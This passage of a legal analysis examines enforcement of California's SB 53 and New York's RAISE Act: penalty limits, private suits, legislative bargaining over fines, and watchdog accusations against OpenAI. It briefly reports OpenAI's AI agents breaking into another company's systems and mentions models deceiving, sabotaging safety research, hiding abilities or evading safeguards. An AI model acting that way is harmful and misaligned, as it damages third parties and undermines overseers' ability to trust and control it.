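McConnell considered these factors in the mesh case. The company had knowingly hidden the risks for almost 20 years, and some patients had suffered permanent injuries. The comparison with other statutes helped the company somewhat, because a federal law on medical devices limited penalties to $1 million. But the penalty was less than 0.5% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion. The court upheld it, even though it was probably the largest penalty upheld in any reported appeal under the two statutes.

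Federal judges in New York use a similar list when they set civil penalties. Forrest considered UPS's culpability, the public harm, the company's profits from the violations and its ability to pay. She decided that only a large penalty would get the attention of senior executives. The Second Circuit disagreed about how large it had to be. The state and city had lost at most $18.8 million in taxes, and UPS had made an estimated profit of $475,000 on the shipments. UPS had also begun to improve its compliance before the lawsuit, which reduced the need for deterrence. The court cut the penalties because Forrest had abused her discretion, so it did not have to decide whether they were unconstitutional. Even after the cut, UPS owed about four times the lost taxes and more than 160 times its profit.

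A $4 million or $10 million penalty against a company with billions in revenue would very likely pass these tests. A $91 million penalty for three late documents and one false statement would be more vulnerable to challenge, especially if the lateness harmed nobody and the company had corrected it voluntarily. The company's wealth would weaken its challenge, even though SB 53 does not make wealth a factor in setting the penalty.

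## Who can sue, and what can private people still do?

Only the attorney general can seek the million-dollar penalties, so an injured person, a misled customer or a local prosecutor has to sue under some other law. In California, a breach of SB 53 may itself help them sue.

### The two enforcement clauses

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, provides that the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) authorizes the attorney general to sue. It adds that nothing in the article should be read to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" (a right for private people or companies to sue over a breach).

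California's clause limits who may collect the penalty and does not mention other lawsuits. New York's clause addresses private suits directly but lacks the word "only". The omission probably matters little, because a local prosecutor would still need legal authority to seek the penalty, and the clause authorizes nobody but the attorney general.

These clauses prevent several groups with an obvious interest in enforcement from seeking the penalty. They include people hurt by a model, customers who relied on a false safety claim, and companies that paid for safety tests while a rival promised the same tests and skipped them. A campaign group can only complain, even if it is the first to notice that a framework is incomplete. District attorneys and city attorneys, who often sue companies under other laws, cannot seek the penalty either.

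California's cities and counties cannot get around this with their own rules, because SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

California gives members of the public one formal role, reporting critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Neither law lets a person who reports a breach force the attorney general to act.

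### Borrowing SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law

A plaintiff could instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law and cite SB 53's rules to show that a business practice was "unlawful". Many more people can sue under that law than can enforce SB 53. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis lists the attorney general, district attorneys and, in some cases, county counsel (a county's own lawyers). Gibson Dunn's *California’s City and County Attorneys Poised to Flex Newly Granted UCL Investigatory Power* adds city attorneys and individuals who lost money or property because of the practice.

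| Who sues | Must they have lost money or property? | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | No | Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, court orders, and repayment to victims |
| District attorney, city attorney or county counsel with authority to sue | No | The same |
| Private person or company | Yes | Court orders and repayment, but no penalties or damages |

The law is unsettled on whether others can borrow SB 53 as a basis for their own claims. The California Supreme Court decided two relevant cases on August 1, 2013, and each side could cite one of them.

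In the Supreme Court of California's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of breaking the disclosure rules in a federal law, the Truth in Savings Act. Congress had once allowed customers to sue for damages under that law but later repealed the provision. The bank argued that the repeal ruled out all private enforcement. The court disagreed, because Congress had kept a clause preserving state laws that were consistent with the federal one. It also reasoned that the customers were enforcing the Unfair Competition Law, not the federal law. The Unfair Competition Law has its own, narrower remedies and uses other laws only to define what is unlawful.

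The second case, the Supreme Court of California's *Zhang v. Super. Ct* (2013), involved a property owner whose insurer had allegedly advertised that it would pay claims properly when it had no intention of doing so. A state statute bans unfair insurance practices, but the court had held in 1988 that the legislature meant only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce it, so the owner could not borrow that statute. She could still sue over the same conduct, because false advertising and an insurer's bad faith were unlawful on other grounds. One justice, Kathryn Werdegar, agreed with the result but called the ban on borrowing the insurance statute "unnecessary dictum", a remark not needed to decide the case.

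Lawyers read these decisions differently. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013) concluded that a plaintiff can borrow any law, whether or not that law allows private suits. The law firm Seyfarth took the view that a plaintiff cannot borrow a statute if the legislature specifically intended to bar private suits, unless it is a federal statute with a clause that preserves state law.

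A developer would rely on the insurance case and the word "only" to argue that California's legislature considered who should enforce SB 53, chose one official, and did not expect a general business statute to let others enforce it.

A plaintiff has the better argument from the text. In both cases, the court said that to block a suit, another statute must actually "bar" it or clearly permit the conduct. SB 53 restricts only the recovery of "a civil penalty described in this section", and a private plaintiff would seek a court order or a refund. SB 53's provision preserving existing rights and remedies also resembles the clause that was decisive in the bank case.

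SB 53 does not explicitly exclude claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, though the legislature can write such an exclusion when it wants one. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth*, a late amendment to that 2026 antitrust bill took certain claims out of the Unfair Competition Law. A court would probably allow at least some Unfair Competition Law suits based on SB 53 violations, but a developer would have a serious argument on appeal.

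### What a local prosecutor could gain

A district attorney could ask for penalties and would not have to show that anyone had lost money. The developer's argument is stronger here than against a private plaintiff, because a local penalty for breaking SB 53 looks much like the penalty that the legislature reserved for the attorney general, whereas the bank case concerned only refunds and court orders. The prosecutor could answer that the Unfair Competition Law makes its remedies cumulative to the "remedies or penalties" in other state laws, so its smaller penalty is an addition to SB 53's larger one.

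Under the Unfair Competition Law, the four violations in the earlier worked example would cost a developer at most $10,000, or $2,500 each. But courts have counted violations of that law much more finely than they are likely to count violations of SB 53. If a prosecutor could prove that 10,000 people had read a false safety statement, and a court counted each reader as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million. The Unfair Competition Law could therefore produce a larger total penalty than SB 53 for a widely read false statement, even though its maximum fine per violation is smaller.

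Such a case might not need SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law separately bans fraudulent practices and misleading advertising. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI takes this approach. A local prosecutor would need SB 53 mainly for breaches that deceived no customer, such as a company's failure to report an incident to the state.

SB 53's main penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. A breach by one of them would still be unlawful, so a prosecutor might borrow that violation to obtain a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law.

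### What a private plaintiff could gain

Private plaintiffs face more obstacles. Since California voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Anyone suing on behalf of others must also meet the requirements for a class action. A campaign group that has only read a defective framework cannot sue, because it has not lost money or property.

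A paying customer has the best chance of suing successfully. If a company falsely claimed that it had followed its framework, and a business bought a subscription because of that claim, a court could order a refund because the developer received the money the business lost. One subscriber's refund would be trivial, but a class of a million people who had each paid $20 a month for a year would have spent $240 million. A judge has broad discretion over repayment and could order much less, since the subscribers got to use the product. They would also have to show that the false claim caused their loss, which would be hard because few people read a developer's safety framework before choosing its chatbot.

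People harmed by a model they never paid for would get less from this route. If a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers, the victim might spend millions on repairs. The Supreme Court of California explained that repayment requires both that the victim lost money and that the defendant received it. The developer would not have received the money spent on repairs, so the victim could ask only for a court order. A competitor that had lost sales would be in much the same position.

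A court order could still be valuable because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for civil penalties, while a judge hearing an Unfair Competition Law case could order a developer to publish a missing report or carry out the tests it had promised. The plaintiff's lawyers could not recover their fees under the Unfair Competition Law itself, although a separate statute sometimes allows fees for suits that benefit the public.

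### Using a breach to prove negligence

An injured person who wants compensation would normally sue for negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. SB 53 does not make the developer automatically liable. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) states that the law "does not impose downstream liability", which is liability for what happens when others use a developer's models.

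A breach could nevertheless be useful evidence. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code tells courts to presume that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff can show four things:

1. The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury came from the kind of event that the statute was meant to prevent.
4. The plaintiff belonged to the group that the statute was meant to protect.

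The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

Causation would usually be the hardest of these to prove. If a model helps someone release a pathogen and the developer reports it on the sixteenth day instead of the fifteenth, the late report did not cause the first infections. Victims would have a stronger argument for causation if the developer had promised to test for that capability but released the model without doing so. They could argue that the test would have revealed the danger and delayed the release.

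The parties would dispute SB 53's purpose under the third and fourth conditions. A developer would point to the legislature's stated intent "to create more transparency" and argue that the law exists to inform the public and the state. The victims would cite the same sentence's call for "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". They would add that a large frontier developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it.

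Even if a court refused to apply the presumption, the framework could help the victims, because a developer that ignored its own safety rules would look careless to many juries. A developer that had followed its framework would cite it as a defense.

New York's ban on private suits makes this argument harder to make there. The ban covers any private right of action "associated with violations", and a developer could claim that automatic liability for a breach would in effect create such a right. The plaintiff would answer that negligence suits existed long before the RAISE Act, which leaves existing remedies in place. A judge might let the jury weigh the breach as evidence without treating it as conclusive.

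A developer in New York could also use its right under the penalty clause to blame another "person, entity, or factor", such as a terrorist who misused the model or a company that removed its safeguards. The clause does not create a new defense or require a jury to accept the argument. Because "factor" is a broad word, a developer might also try to blame the model's own unpredictable behavior. In California, a separate 2025 law, AB 316, rules out part of that argument. Latham & Watkins explain that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

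Victims might not know that a breach had occurred, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff could ask the judge to order the company to hand over its copies, but would first need enough evidence to start a credible case.

### The one private suit that SB 53 allows

SB 53 lets some employees sue if a frontier developer of any size punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to certain recipients, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An employee who wins may receive damages, a court order and legal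 costs, according to Latham & Watkins. The employee must prove only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order during the case, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from reporting.

### The case for leaving enforcement to the state

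Business groups have long argued that letting private people sue encourages weak claims brought to force a settlement. In the bank case, the US and California Chambers of Commerce filed a brief supporting the bank. After the two 2013 decisions, the Pacific Legal Foundation's *California's ever-expanding Unfair Competition Law* predicted "a slew of new cases" against insurers.

California's history gives this argument some support. In 1979, the state's Supreme Court let people sue another person's insurer directly for breaking the insurance practices statute. It reversed itself nine years later, citing a surge in lawsuits, unwarranted settlement demands and rising insurance costs. SB 53 could attract similar suits if anybody could seek $1 million for a missing section of a document. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the penalty was excessive for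 "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They were writing about suits by the state, which has less reason than a private lawyer to pursue a trivial case.

The reply is that the remedy matters more than the number of people who can sue. The insurance suits sought damages. A California appeals court later called the fear of a repeat under the Unfair Competition Law "overblown", because private plaintiffs could get only refunds and court orders. Proposition 64 has since narrowed private suits further. The American Economic Liberties Project, which favors stronger antitrust enforcement, could find only one enforcement action under a law that industry had warned would bring a flood of frivolous litigation.

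Consistency is another reason to have a single enforcer. Dozens of plaintiffs could persuade different judges to define SB 53's undefined terms, such as "violation" and "severity", in different ways. California's attorney general made a related argument in a 1998 Supreme Court of California case. A private organization had sued the supermarket chain Lucky Stores under the Unfair Competition Law for selling cigarettes to minors, which was a crime. The attorney general warned that the suit would turn criminal law into a source of private lawsuits, and the company argued that it intruded on prosecutors' discretion. The court allowed the suit because the organization was not enforcing the criminal law itself. A single enforcer that rarely sues would also leave many terms unclear, since judges define them only when somebody brings a case.

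The confidentiality argument is more specific to AI. Incident reports and risk assessments may describe how a model evaded its safeguards or where a company's security is weak. The legislature warned in SB 53's findings that publicly disclosing such information could threaten safety or compromise the response to an incident. The three business groups feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain even the summaries that companies send to the state. Private suits would give more lawyers and expert witnesses access to such documents. However, judges can seal documents and restrict who sees them. The legislature also accepted some of this risk when it let employees sue, since a retaliation case may depend on the same records.

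### The case against relying on one office

Only the attorney general can enforce each law, so a breach brings no penalty unless that office decides to pursue it. The office has a limited budget and many other duties, and New York's enforcement unit was still hiring in November 2026. Voters in both states elect the attorney general, so priorities can change after an election. An attorney general might also hesitate to sue a large local employer, or choose a case for its publicity. Neither law requires the attorney general to explain a decision not to sue.

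The city attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles argued for preserving other ways to sue in a brief supporting the customers in the bank case. Consumer Attorneys of California and the National Consumer Law Center also filed in support of the customers. According to Gibson Dunn, local prosecutors can demand documents and written answers before filing an Unfair Competition Law suit. An attorney general with few staff might welcome that help. A developer would object that several prosecutors could then pursue it over the same event and disagree about what its framework required.

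California allows private suits under at least one other AI law. SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. The difference from SB 53 may partly reflect who suffers from a breach. A child harmed by a chatbot is an identifiable victim with a reason to sue, whereas a missing risk assessment increases a danger shared by everyone and may cost no particular person any money. Private suits would therefore add most after somebody has been hurt. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly designed to penalize breaches discovered before then, and even a generous private right of action would leave much of that enforcement to the attorney general.

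## How did bargaining lower the maximum fines?

Both laws started with much higher maximums. In September 2025, a week before the legislature's final votes, SB 53's maximum fine per violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A deal with Governor Hochul cut these to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, could have produced fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

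California's amendment cut the fine for the worst repeat offenses but raised the fine for ordinary ones.

### SB 1047 tied fines to the cost of training

SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to prepare safeguards before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

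The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a repeat offense, the limit was 30%. If a training run used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. Even at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

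A maximum fine set as a percentage of training costs also rises without new legislation when companies spend more on training. The committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing power as models in 2023. Cheaper chips would have offset part of the added cost, but SB 1047's maximums would still have risen, while SB 53's maximum will stay at $1 million until the legislature changes it.

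Unlike SB 53's fines, SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied only when a violation led to harm or imminent danger, so a company that published a document late would not have faced them.

SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek court orders, damages (including punitive damages) and legal costs. It imposed separate duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, with fines starting at $50,000 and rising to $100,000. SB 53's penalty clause contains none of this, and the committee called it "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

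### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not explain why the fines later shrank. In the passages of the veto message that the committee reproduced, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not object to heavy fines in those passages, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

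Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and he had to win over Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill.

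### July 2025: three tiers

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the original SB 53 as largely a whistleblower protection bill. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Wiener added the transparency rules in July, when it was in the Assembly. Senators therefore did not vote on the fines until the bill came back to them in its final form.

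The penalty clause in the July 8 version provided for one maximum for most violations and another for willful or reckless ones, but left the amounts blank.

On July 16, the privacy committee approved amendments, with Wiener's agreement, that filled in the amounts and replaced the two categories with three. Under the new clause, reproduced in the committee's July analysis, the maximum depended on whether the company knew it was breaking the law and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

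| Violation | Maximum agreed in July 2025 | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, and created no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, but created no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, but created a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, and created a material risk: first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, and created a material risk: later violation | $10 million | $1 million |

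The committee's example of the mildest kind of violation was publishing a required report late. For a first violation of that kind, the company would have owed nothing if it corrected the problem within 30 days after the attorney general notified it.

Fines would have been easier to predict under this clause than under the final law's undefined "severity" standard, because the maximum depended mainly on whether the violation was knowing and how dangerous it was.

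It would also have made large fines harder to win. To ask for more than $100,000, the attorney general would have had to prove both that the company knew about the violation and that the violation was dangerous. Proof of what a company knew usually comes from internal messages or employees willing to testify, and the state might not have obtained either.

### September 2025: a single maximum

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, took up SB 53 next. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the committee decides in private twice a year which of hundreds of bills may go to a floor vote. It approved SB 53 by a vote of 11–1 on August 29, with amendments that appeared in the September 2 version of the bill.

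The bill specified an amount before September 5, although an analysis of that version for the full Assembly still refers to an "unspecified civil penalty". That passage repeats the July analysis, which described the bill before the committee had filled in the blanks.

The Assembly made the decisive changes in floor amendments on September 5. They were so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee for a second hearing on September 11. In CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener goes through the recent amendments and mentions the fine in one sentence: "We establish a penalty of $1 million per violation." He did not explain why the amount had changed, and no committee member asked.

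The committee's list of amendments describes the change as "Reducing the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million". This is accurate but easy to misread, because the $10 million maximum had applied only to repeat violations in which a company knowingly created a serious danger. For a first such violation, the maximum stayed at $1 million. For a harmless late report, it rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the company lost its right to correct the problem first.

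The final clause could be weaker or stronger overall, depending on how companies break the law. If most violations are missing or defective documents, the September version gives the state far more bargaining power, since a $10,000 fine would barely affect a company with $500 million in revenue. But the maximum fine for a company that repeatedly and knowingly endangers people is 90% lower. A judge can still treat a deliberate, dangerous violation as more severe than an innocent one, but only within the $1 million limit.

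Two other wording changes affected what the state could penalize. One narrowed the scope from any "violation of this chapter" by a large developer, in the July text, to four listed kinds of failure in the final clause. The other may have widened it. The July text required a company to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety protocol, as the framework was then called, and by September 2 the bill also required the company to comply with it. A court might have read "implement" to include compliance, but the later wording makes it much clearer that the state can penalize a company for breaking its own commitments.

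### What else the amendments removed

The late amendments also made violations less common and harder to discover, which may matter as much as the amount of the fine.

From 2030, the July version of SB 53 would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to check. A summary would have gone to the attorney general within 30 days. In July, the committee had argued for audits by comparing developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Industry groups and others doubted whether enough qualified auditors existed, so the bill delayed the requirement until 2030. The amendments removed it. Newsom signed two bills in 2026 that set up a framework for outside assessments of AI systems and a state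 registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported, but SB 53 still requires no audit.

The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general, who could sue them, rather than to the Office of Emergency Services.

The July list of reportable incidents included model-weight thefts that hurt nobody, any loss of control that damaged property, and the first time a model reached a danger threshold that the company itself had set.

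Companies would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. They now send the state confidential summaries instead, so outsiders are less likely to notice if something is missing or false.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them.

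The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

The expected cost of enforcement shows how much the attorney general's role shrank. Under the earlier version, the attorney general's Department of Justice would also have received incident reports and published information about them, and it expected to need eight employees at about $2 million a year. The analysis of the amended September 5 version estimated that costs might start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired enforcement staff, and that the total would depend on whether the attorney general brought any cases.

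### Who asked for what in California

Three business groups led the public bargaining: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and TechNet, which represents technology companies. They opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In July, they asked for 60 days to correct any violation and for enforcement to focus on "material failures to comply" rather than technical paperwork errors. They also wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones.

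They won many of their other requests. The final law lets a company put its transparency report in an existing document such as a system card, requires less detail in the framework, and leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules. They also got the good-faith exception for false statements, though it is less generous than the rule they wanted because a statement must also be reasonable.

The groups did worse on the fines. The July text gave companies 30 days to correct minor first violations, but the final text gives them none. The groups' September letter complained about a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, which makes sense only because the amendments had abolished the $10,000 tier. If industry lobbyists wrote the final penalty clause, either they did not sign this letter or they accepted a trade that it did not mention.

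Another industry association, Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that the state might penalize developers acting responsibly, and that the resulting uncertainty could drive AI development out of California. Some legislators had similar economic worries. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked Wiener how the state could be sure it would not stifle innovation. He replied that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction, and called SB 53 "very light touch".

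The large AI companies took different positions. Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had provided technical assistance. In a letter to the committee, Anthropic argued that competition could otherwise lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that companies that broke their commitments should "face monetary penalties", but it did not propose an amount. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that a company following federal or international frameworks should count as complying with the state's rules. Google took no public position. Meta started a political fundraising group to fight AI regulation.

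The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, accepted the smaller maximum. Encode's Adam Billen told the committee that the last round of amendments came from negotiations "both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Wiener also said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so Wiener and the sponsors had good reason to settle the terms with his staff before the final vote.

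Some supporters of regulation also thought a modest fine was worth having. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, said that technology companies think in transactional terms, so even a low fine sends them a message. Without a financial penalty, she said, they would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

### What is not known about the California deal

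Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. This list covers nearly everyone with an interest in the bill, so it does not show who asked for the lower maximum.

The newspaper interviewed Wiener on September 17, four days after the bill passed, and he said he could not recall many of the details. When it asked his staff why the bill had changed and who was involved in particular edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". The newspaper found nobody in the Capitol who took credit for the edits.

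The committee analyses don't identify who suggested $1 million, who wanted to abolish the tiers, or whether these were parts of one bargain. They also don't show whether Newsom would have vetoed the bill with a $10 million maximum. The companies may have gained a lower maximum fine while the state gained a simpler clause, under which it does not have to prove what a company knew. This is a guess, but it would explain both the lower maximum and the removal of the tiers.

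Outsiders had little opportunity to influence the result. The committee heard the bill only six days after the floor amendments and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. It allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, and approved the bill 12–1. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 the next day.

### How New York's governor could change a bill that had passed

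California's bargaining over the fines took place before the final vote, while the important bargaining in New York came afterward because of how the state's governors handle bills.

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot edit it, and the legislature needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A bill that passes in June may not reach her until much later in the year, after the regular session has ended. If she threatens a veto then, the sponsors cannot quickly pass a revised version. They can accept the changes she wants or risk starting again the following year.

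The two sides usually put their agreement into a chapter amendment, which the legislature passes when it returns in January. The governor has already signed the original text by then, and it remains law if the legislature fails to act, so the arrangement depends partly on trust. Legislative leaders have a strong reason to keep the deal because they will need the governor to sign other bills.

The New York governor's bargaining power comes mainly from timing. The legislature votes on the original bill in public, but the governor's staff and legislative leaders can negotiate changes to it in private. The terms are largely settled by the time the legislature votes on the amendment.

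### From $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million

The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for a repeat violation. These amounts equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, the spending on computing power that brought a company under the act at the time. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same maximums for the cheapest model it covered. Unlike SB 1047's fines, the RAISE Act's would not have grown with the cost of training.

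In the fall of 2025, New York's bill looked much tougher than California's new law, and the San Francisco Public Press suggested that it might have withstood industry lobbying better. But MultiState noted in October that Hochul could still ask for amendments, and predicted that she might use them to bring the bill closer to SB 53. It also saw a political reason for her to do so, because two large states with similar laws could better answer opponents who argued that Congress had to override a "patchwork" of state AI rules.

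MultiState's prediction was correct. The statute's maximums were $10 million and $30 million for about three months after Hochul signed the original bill. The chapter amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, lowered them to $1 million and $3 million.

New York's maximum fines for first and later violations both fell by exactly 90%. The state adopted California's maximum for a first violation but kept a higher one for later violations. That higher maximum is still three times the first, as it was in the June version and in SB 1047.

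New York most likely lowered the fines to match California, since the amendment copied so much else from SB 53. Hochul's public complaint about vague obligations explains why she wanted to rewrite the companies' duties, but not why the fines fell, because a clearer law could have kept the larger amounts. As in California, the available record does not show who first proposed the new figures or whether the sponsors tried to keep the old ones.

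### The same four violations under each version

In the earlier worked example, a developer committed four violations: two missing transparency reports, one unreported incident and one false statement. The table shows the most the developer could have owed for four violations under each version. Its two columns use the example's two possible readings of a later violation. For SB 1047, the table assumes a training run using $1 billion of computing power and four violations that each caused harm or imminent danger.

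| Version | If an earlier judgment is needed | If an earlier breach is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | $400 million | $1 billion |
| SB 53 in July 2025, all four unknowing and harmless | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| SB 53 in July 2025, all four knowing and dangerous | $4 million | $31 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | $4 million | $4 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $40 million | $100 million |
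| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | $4 million | $10 million |

Under SB 1047, the fines for four such violations could have equaled the cost of the developer's computing power, with 10% of that cost for the first violation and 30% for each of the other three. But the example's four failures would not all have qualified for these fines, because a missing report does not usually hurt anyone.

Under SB 53's July version, the developer could have owed at most $31 million for the four violations if it had not already committed one of the worst kind. The maximum would have been $1 million for the first violation and $10 million for each of the other three. If it had already committed a violation of the worst kind, the maximum for the four would have been $40 million.

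A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose the developer overlooked the two reports without endangering anyone, knowingly made a false statement that created no material risk, and knowingly hid an incident in a way that put lives at risk. The July maximums would have been $10,000 for each report, $100,000 for the statement and $1 million for the incident, a total of $1.12 million. The final law's maximum for the same conduct is $4 million.

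## Has either penalty been used?

As of early December 2026, no court was known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, and there was no public sign that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked for one. New York's penalty cannot have been used, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by then. In that time, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating it, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the suit relies on older, more general laws.

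### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to rate the dangers of its models. The rating means a model might help someone do significant harm by hacking.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

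OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

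Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

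A court would have to decide how to read an unclear promise that a company wrote for itself, and SB 53 gives no rule for this. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, which would favor the state, but they also tend to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt when a law imposes a penalty, which would favor OpenAI. The safety report would not settle the question, because a clarification published on the day of release is weak evidence of what OpenAI had promised beforehand.

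OpenAI might also argue that the Preparedness Framework was not the document SB 53 required it to follow, because in May it published a separate one to meet the law's requirements. But unless OpenAI had published some other qualifying framework by February, it would be admitting that it had missed the law's central requirement.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Its later silence therefore doesn't show that it rejected the accusation. If the state sued and won, the case would most likely involve one broken commitment for one model, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million.

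### September 2026: the Astra release

The Midas Project next accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year, most recently with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The commitment at issue is in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI committed to particular safeguards for each tier.

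OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models have no sections matching the four categories and do not mention the tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

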